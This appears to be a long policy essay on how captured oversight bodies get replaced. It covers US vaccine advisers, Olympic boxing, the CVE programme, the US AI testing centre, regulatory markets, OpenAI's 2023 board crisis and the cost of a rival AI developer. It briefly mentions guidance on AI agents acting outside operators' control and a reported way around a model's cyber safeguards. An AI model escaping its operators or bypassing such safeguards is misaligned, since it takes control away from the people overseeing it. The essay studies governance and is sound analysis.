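The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. In the health department's announcement (HHS, 2025), he promised that the committee would no longer be a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". He also wrote in a newspaper that it had "persistent conflicts of interest", according to ASCP's *Kennedy Removes Every Member Of Committee That Advises CDC On Vaccines* (2025). The department had a political reason too, because the previous administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and the new one could not otherwise have chosen a majority until 2028.

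Kennedy was in effect accusing the vaccine industry of capturing the committee. The worry is not absurd, because drug companies pay for a lot of vaccine research. But CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* pointed out that the statement gave no details of any conflicts of interest among the members he removed.

Critics thought the dismissals were themselves the capture. Epocrates' *RFK Jr abruptly dismisses all members of CDC vaccine panel* reported that Georges Benjamin, head of the American Public Health Association, called them a "coup". Kennedy had been an anti-vaccine activist and now chose every member. In March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, concluded that Kennedy had not complied with a law requiring balanced advisory panels and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).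 The ruling was about how Kennedy chose the members, so it falls short of the proof of capture that Carpenter and Moss ask for, but it is better evidence than the government offered against the old members.

### Copying the schedule

Nobody needs permission to publish vaccine advice. The University of Minnesota's infectious disease research centre launched the Vaccine Integrity Project in April 2025, before the dismissals, with money from a private foundation. The project reviews the evidence on vaccines, including the hepatitis B injection that American babies usually get within a day of birth (Vaccine Integrity Project, 2025). It found no benefit in delaying that dose, according to Maine AAP's *Vaccine Review Finds No Benefit in Delaying Hep B Birth Dose* (2026).

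For decades, the American Academy of Pediatrics published a childhood vaccine schedule nearly identical to the CDC's. When the government began cutting its schedule, the academy stopped matching it. By January 2026 the federal schedule recommended routine vaccination against 11 diseases instead of 17. The academy's departure comes close to a fork in Berg and Berg's sense.

State governments then chose which schedule to follow. Kates and Bell (2026), in *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines*, counted Washington, D.C., as a state and found that 22 states had departed from federal advice on at least some childhood vaccines by September 2025, and 28 by 20 January 2026. The number that had departed on all childhood vaccines rose from nine to 25 over the same period. Most said they would follow the academy. Two alliances, one of four western states and the other of ten north-eastern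 states and New York City, coordinated much of this. The western alliance told parents to vaccinate every newborn against hepatitis B within 24 hours of birth, according to Oregon Health Authority's *West Coast Health Alliance, OHA, leading national medical organizations continue to recommend*.

The movement then nearly stopped. KFF's *Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) put the total at 30 on 4 May, the same as in March. By January, every state with a Democratic governor except Virginia had broken away, but only four with Republican governors had. Virginia's governor had just taken office. Party loyalty seems to have helped the first states act together and then kept most others from joining.

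The substitutes also had far less money than the government. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, said medical societies could not replace a properly working ACIP because "we don't have those resources". He called their guidance a necessary "Band-Aid" in IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

### The powers behind the advice

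Federal law requires most private health plans to cover, at no charge to the patient, vaccines that ACIP recommends and the CDC adopts. A state alliance's recommendations cannot trigger this federal requirement. According to KFF's *Recent Changes in Federal Vaccine Recommendations*, two of seven recent changes removed the requirement, three extended it and two did not affect it. Plans still had to cover a vaccine when the new advice was for parents to decide with a doctor.

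Insurers filled some of the gap voluntarily. AHIP, a trade association whose members cover more than 200 million Americans, said its members would pay through 2026 for everything on ACIP's list as it stood on 1 September 2025. Insurance Business' *US insurers back vaccines through 2027 as Trump signs EO* reported that AHIP announced in May 2026 that members would keep covering routine vaccines through 2027. The 2025 pledge gave the substitute bodies most of what they wanted without recognising any of them, because insurers kept using an old version of the official list. Outsiders who dislike a captured body's new decisions may find this easier than choosing a successor. But an old list becomes less useful as new vaccines appear, and insurers can drop a voluntary promise.

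Two other powers were harder to replace. Since 1993 ACIP has decided which vaccines the government buys under Vaccines for Children, a programme that serves roughly half of American children, mostly from poorer families. No state alliance has a budget that large. Many states had also tied pharmacists' authority to vaccinate to ACIP's recommendations so that the rules would keep up with the science. When federal policy on COVID-19 vaccines changed in 2025, people in seven states needed a prescription to get one at a pharmacy, according to Scientific American's *What State-by-State Rules Mean for Your COVID Shot*. Pharmacies had given nearly 90% of COVID-19 vaccines the season before.

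80million's *States Take Action to 'Immunize' Vaccine Access* explains that states can rewrite their own pharmacy laws and require more from the insurance plans they regulate. States were in a stronger position than a group of resigning scientists would be, because they already held legal powers and only had to stop tying them to the federal committee.

### What the court could and could not do

The pediatrics academy also sued the government, along with other medical groups. Exit and voice, in Hirschman's terms, worked together here, as they had in East Germany. Murphy's order of 16 March 2026 blocked the January schedule, set aside the new committee's votes and stopped 13 of its members from serving. The order did more for the national schedule than any of the breakaway bodies had. The government appealed only against the block on its appointees.

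ACIP has not met since the ruling, and by early October it had cancelled two meetings. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that Kennedy was afraid to appoint anyone new in case Murphy blocked them too. David Barron, one of the appeals judges, complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed blocking the appointees. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, listed decisions that were delayed because the committee was not meeting, including whether to offer an extra early measles dose during an outbreak.

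The government also found other ways to change the advice. A new charter in June narrowed ACIP's role in recommending vaccines, according to Walensky. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reported that President Trump signed an order in August recommending fewer vaccines for most children. In September a federal judge in California let a group of states continue a separate challenge to the cuts because the cuts might raise the states' costs.

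### World Boxing

In Olympic boxing, recognition by the International Olympic Committee (IOC) mattered more than all the other assets of the old governing body, the International Boxing Association (IBA). The IBA trained the sport's judges and ran its world championships. The IOC suspended it in 2019 over its finances, governance and judging. In 2021 an investigation led by the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren found that officials had manipulated bouts at the 2016 Olympics. The IOC also objected to the IBA's dependence, under its Russian president, Umar Kremlev, on a single sponsor, the Russian state gas company Gazprom. The IBA replied that it had reformed and that the IOC was treating it unfairly.

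Some members tried to change the association from within. Boris van der Vorst, head of the Dutch federation, planned to stand against Kremlev in May 2022, but the association barred him from running just before the vote. The Court of Arbitration for Sport found that the association had been wrong to bar him. That September the association's congress voted by a large majority against rerunning the election. Van der Vorst and officials from several other countries, including Britain, Germany and the United States, announced World Boxing in April 2023.

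The IOC withdrew its recognition of the old association ten weeks later, which it had never done to a federation before. It had run the boxing at the Tokyo Olympics itself and did so again in Paris. It left boxing off the initial programme for the 2028 Los Angeles Games, and in 2024 it told national federations to agree on a new international body by early 2025 if they wanted the sport to return.

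Most national federations waited to join World Boxing, which had only about 30 members after its first congress in November 2023. A federation that joined early risked its place in the IBA's tournaments, where boxers could win substantial prize money, without gaining an Olympic place. In August 2024 Asia's boxing confederation voted to stay with the IBA. But World Boxing had 78 members by February 2025, when the IOC provisionally recognised it. The IOC restored boxing to the 2028 Olympic programme the following month, and many more federations then joined.

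The IOC would recognise only a body with broad membership, while many federations would join only a body that the IOC was likely to recognise. The deadline helped to break this deadlock by giving everyone the same date and the same reason to act. It worked much like the pledges in the earlier example. It also helped that the federations had only one serious candidate to join.

World Boxing could copy the rules of the sport and recruit people who knew how to run tournaments, but the IBA kept its sponsors, bank balance and titles. World Boxing started with little money, mostly from its members and its own sponsors. The IBA went on holding championships but could no longer offer a route to the Olympics.

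Boxing is therefore the clearest success among these cases, but it depended on unusual conditions. The IOC alone controlled the prize that nearly every amateur boxer wanted, and it was already hostile to the old federation. If the people who captured the old federation had also captured the IOC, World Boxing would probably have stayed small. Even with the IOC's help, World Boxing won provisional recognition only 22 months after its founding and nearly six years after the old federation's suspension. Membership figures also cannot show whether the judging has become more honest.

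### Preparing to leave the CVE programme

A flaw in widely used software can appear in thousands of products. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known flaw a number so that people know they are discussing the same one. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in Log4j, a small program that many servers used for logging. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the programme under a contract with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. More than 400 software companies and other organisations assign numbers for flaws in their own areas.

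On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its funding would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. A single government agency had nearly closed the programme by letting a contract lapse. Nobody had captured the programme, but someone who wanted to control it could make the same threat deliberately.

Three alternatives appeared within about a month, all prepared earlier. Members of the CVE board had spent a year planning a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme and find other funders. They announced it on 16 April. The EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own database in May, as a 2022 law required. Luxembourg's publicly funded computer emergency centre proposed GCVE, a system in which many organisations would issue numbers without a central office.

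Hardly anyone left CVE. Its records are free to copy, but the numbers are useful because vendors, security tools and customers all use the same ones. The new European database gives flaws its own numbers but takes much of its information from CVE, so it would need new sources if CVE closed. Some official rules also depend on CVE numbers. For example, CISA's list of flaws that federal agencies must fix by a deadline includes only flaws with a CVE number. The organisations that assign the numbers would probably decide the result of a split, because a new programme could not keep up without them.

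The planning for a foundation may have influenced CISA, which published a plan for the programme in September 2025. CISA promised to involve more outsiders and look at other sources of funding, but it wanted the government to stay in charge and argued that private control would create conflicts of interest. This is roughly what a leader who feared a fork would do. But the near-closure had embarrassed CISA, which might have made the same promises even if nobody had planned a foundation.

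Preparing for a split was much cheaper than carrying one out. If funding had stopped in April 2025, the foundation would have had a year's planning behind it, though perhaps not enough money or staff to take over at once. The Vaccine Integrity Project had a two-month head start on Kennedy. World Boxing, by contrast, began only after its founders had lost their dispute within the old association. A substitute for a government AI testing centre could prepare in advance, as the foundation and the Vaccine Integrity Project did.

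### Do rival authorities confuse people?

Medical Economics (2026) pointed out that a family doctor's patients could now see three different vaccine schedules for the same child, from the federal government, their state and a medical society. Kates and Bell warned that this could lower vaccination rates that were already falling.

The Northeast Public Health Collaborative, one of the state alliances, blamed the federal government for creating confusion among families and said the January changes had skipped established procedures, according to California Insider's *Majority of States Reject CDC Changes to Child Vaccine Schedule*. On this view, if the states and doctors had kept quiet, parents would have had a single schedule, but a bad one. That is a good reply if the substitutes' advice is better, as the evidence on newborns suggests. But a parent who already distrusts experts can't easily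 tell which side is captured. The same article reported that the pediatrics academy partners with vaccine manufacturers, which is close to Kennedy's objection to the old committee.

A study of health records allows a partial test by measuring how many of 1.3 million American infants received the hepatitis B vaccine within a day of birth (Hillenbrand 2026, *Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccination Falls to 65.6% in US Infants*; Masters 2026, *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling*).

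| Period | Vaccinated within a day of birth |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 80.6% |
| 2022 | 79.8% |
| 2025 | 69.0% |
| First half of 2026 | 65.6% |

The rate began to fall in July 2023, almost two years before Kennedy dismissed the committee. If it was steady before July 2023, it then fell by about 5.4 percentage points a year until mid-2025 and by about 4.5 points a year afterwards. This rough calculation from averages gives no sign that the dispute sped up the national decline or that the substitutes stopped it.

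The figures for babies of infected mothers, who face the greatest danger, are more worrying. Their vaccination rate fell from around 98% in 2025 to around 94% in 2026, according to *Newborn vaccination rates for hepatitis B drop sharply* (Chatlani, 2026). The committee's vote in December 2025 was only about babies whose mothers had tested negative, so some parents or hospitals may have misunderstood the change. Masters, the study's lead author, links the longer decline partly to "information coming from different places that are disagreeing", but the researchers also suggest wider distrust of medicine as a possible cause.

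Data on older children are less informative. The share of children starting kindergarten with an exemption from a required vaccine rose from 3.6% to 4.2% in the 2025–26 school year, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026). The CDC described coverage as still high. Most of these children would have had their early vaccines before 2025, so the figures mainly reflect older decisions and an existing trend.

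A better test would compare hospitals on either side of a border between a state that kept the old newborn advice and one that followed the CDC. The states already differ in politics and in trust of doctors, so researchers would need to measure whether the gap between the hospitals widened after December 2025. They would have only about three months of data on the federal change, because the court put it on hold in March.

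Confusion is easier to prevent in computer security. Under GCVE, each organisation includes its own number in the identifiers of the flaws it lists. Zero is reserved for existing CVE entries, so the Log4j flaw becomes GCVE-0-2021-44228. Matching can still fail when two organisations describe the same flaw separately. CVE published about 40,000 records in 2024, so an error rate of 5% would leave about 2,000 flaws a year mismatched. But engineers can correct a mismatch later and fix the flaw without first deciding which organisation to trust, whereas parents have to choose between conflicting vaccine schedules, within about a day for the hepatitis B birth dose.

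## Rebuilding an overseer of frontier AI

Unlike the states that broke with the federal vaccine committee, the people who test frontier AI for the US government have no budget or legal powers of their own. They work in a small unit of the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). If someone captured the unit, its staff would have to rebuild it from whatever they could take with them or borrow.

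### How independent is the US testing centre?

In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, two anonymous former officials said that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's.

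The centre's leadership had been unstable since April, when the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent body, is now also its acting director.

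A month before the AP story, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a more formal change. Three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre. By June, Republican senator Ted Budd was already writing to the two men to ask that the centre be allowed to publish again, as his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows.

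The centre still publishes some material. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes an instruction to pause public reports on the centre's reviews of AI models, but guidance has continued to appear. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act outside their operators' control. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on evaluation methods, followed in late November. The centre's website also lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-June. The pause therefore seems to cover the reports outsiders would most need, those on how particular models performed, and perhaps only those on American models.

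All this shows that the centre has little independence, but it never had much. It is only partly an overseer, because its official mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes serving as the AI industry's main contact in government and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

Capture is much harder to establish. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that a special interest had deliberately turned the centre's work against the public interest. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, or that an AI company asked for the reports to stop. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A president can also take a closer interest in a unit of the executive branch without capturing it. The critics in the AP story reasonably worry that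 officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry, but the best evidence of whether they have done so is the unpublished reports.

Other people told the AP that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more funding. They have a point, because even an independent centre can't protect anyone if nobody consults it. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to the Treasury secretary, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). But influence that depends on the president's goodwill gives testers a reason to avoid unwelcome results, and the president can withdraw that influence at any time.

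Congress could give the centre a firmer basis by writing it into law and authorising its funding. In June the House science committee advanced a bill to do both, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. A statute could also require the centre to publish. It probably could not stop a president from firing the centre's director, because of the Supreme Court's decision on the Federal Trade Commission four days after the committee advanced the bill.

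### What the staff could take with them

If the centre's testers concluded that it had been captured and left together, they would take their skills and much of the published method with them. American copyright law does not protect works that federal employees write as part of their jobs, so anyone in the country may reuse the centre's guidance. From its first day, a new body could also use Inspect, the testing software that the UK's AI Security Institute publishes under an open licence.

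Officials who took unpublished results, however, could lose their careers or face prosecution. The pause on model reports therefore keeps information from the public and also shrinks the record that a breakaway body could lawfully copy. A captor who expected a fork would have good reason to order the same pause.

A breakaway team would have no access to classified knowledge. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. According to Budd's letter, the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. CAISSI leads only unclassified evaluations. A breakaway team could test whether a model finds flaws in software, for example, but it could not learn which of those flaws an intelligence agency already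 knew about.

The team would also need access to models before their release so that it could test them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies that had agreed to provide this access by May 2026. Those agreements are with the government and would not transfer to the team. Each company could sign a new agreement with the team, or refuse to avoid annoying the people still in charge.

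Money may be the smallest of these problems. Several charitable foundations could afford ten million dollars a year, although the testers would compete for staff and computing power with some of the richest companies in the world.

### Who else could do the job

A breakaway team would not be starting in an empty field, since other bodies already do parts of this work.

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | California and New York | METR | Private auditors |
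|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | More than 100, many in law and policy | Few AI specialists | Dozens | Varies by firm |
| Test methods | Its own, many published | Partly from outside experts | Mostly the companies' own | Its own, many published | Their own, often confidential |
| Access to unreleased models | If the company agrees | Limited, but strong powers after release | Documents only | If the company agrees | If the client agrees |
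| Classified knowledge | British | Depends on member states | Little | Little | Little, unless a government clears them |
| Money | About $80 million a year | EU budget | State budgets | Donations | Usually fees from the firms they check |
| Power to compel or stop | None | Fines, restrictions and recalls | Fines | None | None |

The British institute's work is the most similar to CAISSI's, and the two have run joint tests. The British institute has far more money, but no law requires companies to show it anything. Its access to models may also depend on the US government, which has not published its framework for testing frontier models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, whoever captured the American centre might be able to weaken the British one too.

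METR, a non-profit in California, tests models for dangerous abilities. It does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access to their models. When it published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR disclosed, to its credit, that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. It said that none of its other published reports were subject to this condition. A tester with no legal right of access must accept such terms or go without seeing the model.

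The EU's AI Office has legal powers that METR and the British institute lack. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

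That last power could matter a lot to a fork. The Commission could hire a breakaway American team, whose findings would then have legal consequences in a market that most large AI companies want to serve. The International Olympic Committee did something similar for World Boxing. But the Commission would have to be willing to do this, probably over Washington's objections, and its orders would not stop a company from training a dangerous model in the United States or using it internally.

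California and New York can make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but their laws don't let them block a release. California's law has applied since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, which a company that spends billions on computing could easily afford. New York's takes effect in 2027 and creates an office to oversee developers.

The pieces might work better together. A breakaway team could test models with British software and donors' money, and the EU or a state could act on the results. This would depend on several governments and on the companies' cooperation, so a determined captor could interfere at several points.

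### The power to stop a release

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can take a frontier model off the market. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that, under the order, developers would voluntarily give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before other partners. The order also stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing.

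Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to keep two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models off for everyone. The company said that the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities, that the problem was narrow, and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*). The models returned on 1 July.

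On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a wider release in July.

Critics with quite different politics said this amounted to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agreed, and warned that a president could use the power to favour allies or punish enemies. It also conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The government's defenders can point out that it acted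 on a security concern within days, as people usually want an overseer of dangerous technology to do.

A legal analysis in Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly frustrate any licensing scheme without a basis in statute. That may be right about a formal scheme, but the department relied on its export-control powers and Anthropic complied at once, so the government did not have to defend a licensing scheme in court.

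For anyone planning a fork, this power is the largest external asset. It took effect overnight and never belonged to the testing centre, so the centre's staff could not have taken any of it with them. Whoever holds it could also use it against a fork, because a company waiting for permission to release a model has a strong reason not to help the government's critics test it.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials were abusing the White House's framework for testing AI models if they didn't know its rules. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information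 on AI Testing Framework*).

The federal government may also limit what the states can do in its place. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order aimed at overriding such laws with federal policy, and Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes the June order as building on it. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, however, so state laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. By June 2026 the administration had joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and a bipartisan draft bill would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Congress could override state laws for reasons unrelated to capture, but doing so would still remove one of the few substitutes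 for federal oversight that have any legal power.

### Letting companies choose their overseer

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a system in which substitute overseers would always be available. In *Regulatory Markets*, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve them. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules, but may choose which one and switch. The government checks the results and can suspend or withdraw a regulator's licence.

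The case for private regulation is that governments are short of technical staff and write rules slowly. Private regulators could pay better salaries, invest in new testing methods, and compete to find cheaper ways of reaching the same level of safety. A company with an incompetent regulator could leave it.

The trouble is that a company could also leave a competent one. Suppose a strict regulator has five clients and makes $1 million a year from each. If it quietly became lenient, it would attract five more and earn another $5 million. Suppose also that its licence is worth $20 million in future profits, and that the government has a probability p of catching it and withdrawing the licence. Leniency then pays if

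$5 million > p × $20 million,

which means whenever p is below 25%. With p at 40%, the regulator expects to lose $8 million by being lenient and stays strict. If the industry persuades the government to look less carefully and p falls to 10%, the expected loss is only $2 million. The industry would not have to influence the private regulators at all. Each of them would become lenient by itself, and any that refused would lose clients to the others.

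Hadfield and Clark recognise that the system is only as good as the government's checks on the regulators. This brings back the regress of guardians, since someone has to watch the office that licenses the regulators. That office would have a narrower task than a full regulator because it would mostly measure outcomes, which is an advantage when the outcomes are frequent enough to count. It could measure the rate of minor accidents within a year, but not the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, so a lenient regulator might look excellent until a catastrophe occurred.

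Other proposals make the arrangement voluntary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would give companies some protection from lawsuits if a licensed private body certified them. A 2025 California bill took a similar approach but did not pass. These schemes reward certification rather than require it, so a company that disliked every certifier could go without one. That would put certifiers under even more pressure to please the companies they certify.

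A fork would be unusually easy in such a market. Honest inspectors could leave a lenient regulator and apply for a licence to open their own, and the licence would give them the official recognition that most breakaway bodies lack. But they would still need an AI company to hire them, and the most willing companies would probably be the careful ones, which need strict inspection least.

The experiment with Gujarat's pollution auditors suggests that companies should not choose their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes also test models. The paper calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned them to companies, the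 industry would have one target to capture instead of many, but evaluators would at least have no financial reason to be lenient, since leniency would not win them clients.

### How OpenAI's staff overruled its board

The most successful threat of exit in AI so far targeted an overseer. In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. It could fire the chief executive, and its duty was to the organisation's mission, not to investors. On Friday 17 November four of its six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving almost no details.

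Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Late the following Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

Clark and colleagues' game fits this case well. The staff had somewhere good to go, so E was high, and OpenAI was worth little without them, so L was high too. The letter let each employee see how many others had signed, which dealt with the coordination problem. Microsoft could even supply what leavers normally have to abandon. Its chief executive said that week that it had the people, computing power, data and legal rights to carry on the work alone. The people the board was supposed to oversee had access to almost everything that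 a fork of an oversight body would lack.

The staff thought they were saving an important organisation, not defeating oversight. Their letter said the directors had shown by their conduct that they were not competent to oversee OpenAI. It also said the directors had told the company's leaders that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. On this account, a handful of people had endangered the company without giving a reason.

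Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, said in 2024 that he had for years withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. She said the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. Ilya Sutskever, another of the four, had written a 52-page memo alleging "a consistent pattern of lying", but he soon regretted the dismissal and signed the employees' letter. Toner also said that staff had been led to believe the company would collapse without Altman, and that some feared retaliation. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

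A law firm reviewed the affair and reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The review does not settle who was right, because the new board commissioned it and OpenAI published only a summary.

The directors' silence in those first days was probably their worst mistake. They were asking people to accept a large loss without saying what it was for, and an overseer that does this will have few defenders when the people it oversees threaten to leave. But the staff did not have to be right for their threat to work. The same letter, with the same signatures and the same offer from Microsoft, would have worked just as well against a board that had caught a chief executive hiding a dangerous result.

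### Threats to leave a jurisdiction

Companies can put similar pressure on governments. In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied that there was no point in trying blackmail. Within days, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. OpenAI said it had only described what would happen if compliance proved technically impossible. The EU passed the Act the next year with rules for general-purpose models, so if this was a threat, it did not prevent regulation, though it may have affected the details.

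In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, arguing in part that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that moving its headquarters would not exempt a company, because the bill covered any that did business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main objection was that it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses, so the veto is weak evidence that OpenAI's warning swayed him.

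A third case shows how a company's possible departure can become part of a negotiation even if nobody threatens it. In 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. The Wall Street Journal reported that September that executives had discussed leaving California if the state opposed the plan. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave, and Altman later said he had told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued. When Bonta announced in October that he would not oppose the restructuring, he listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions he had won, alongside commitments on safety. Bonta's job was to protect a charity's assets, but he had evidently also been thinking about keeping a large employer in the state.

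Wiener's answer points to the best defence, which is for an overseer with a large market to tie its rules to sales there. A company can move its offices fairly cheaply, but it loses customers if it leaves a market. California and the EU can use this defence, but if a small country passes a strict law, companies may stop offering their newest models there. The governments most willing to recognise a breakaway overseer might be small ones with little to lose, and their recognition would give it very little power over the companies.

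## What cannot be copied or undone in frontier AI

When an AI overseer fails, people could try to replace the overseer or the AI system it was watching, but replacing one does not replace the other. A breakaway testing team can warn the public about a model but cannot switch it off if it runs on somebody else's computers. People who copy a model control their own copy, but nobody checks what they do with it, and the original keeps running. Blockchain users rarely face this choice, because the software that holds the ledger also checks new blocks against the rules.

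Replacing the AI system makes most sense when the developer is part of the problem. If a company has captured its regulator, an honest report about the company's model may change nothing. A rival developer with a similar model would at least give customers, staff and governments an alternative.

### What a rival developer would need

| Ingredient | Can departing staff take it? | How could they replace it? |
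|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, the developer owns them | Download an open-weight model or train a new one |
| Training code | No, but they know how it works | Rewrite it, using published tools |
| Data | No | Collect it, buy it or generate it with other models |
| Chips | No | Rent them from a cloud company |
| Power | No | It normally comes with rented chips |
| Staff | Yes, if enough people leave together | Hire from other developers |

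Chips are the hardest of these to replace. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips. It estimates that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers it covers, was using the equivalent of 615,000. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

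OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI, so a breakaway group would not have to build data centres either. But it would have few companies to rent from. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Several of them develop their own models or have invested in an existing developer. They might still rent to a newcomer that could pay, since xAI agreed in 2026 to rent a whole data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

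Computing power was also available to a breakaway group. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers together probably had under half of the world total at the end of 2025. This may not last. In the article's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them, and their computing power grows a third faster each year than the world total. They would have about 80% within five years, and a breakaway group would then struggle to find chips at any price.

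### An estimate of the money and months

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is more than it spent in the first half of the year, for which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) cites the company's prospectus. At the third-quarter rate, it would spend about $40 billion a year.

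A newcomer would not need all of that. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving users. If Anthropic does the same, its research costs $20 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, with the rest going to experiments, generated data and unreleased models. A tenth of $20 billion is $2 billion, which should pay for several runs, since Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive single run in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

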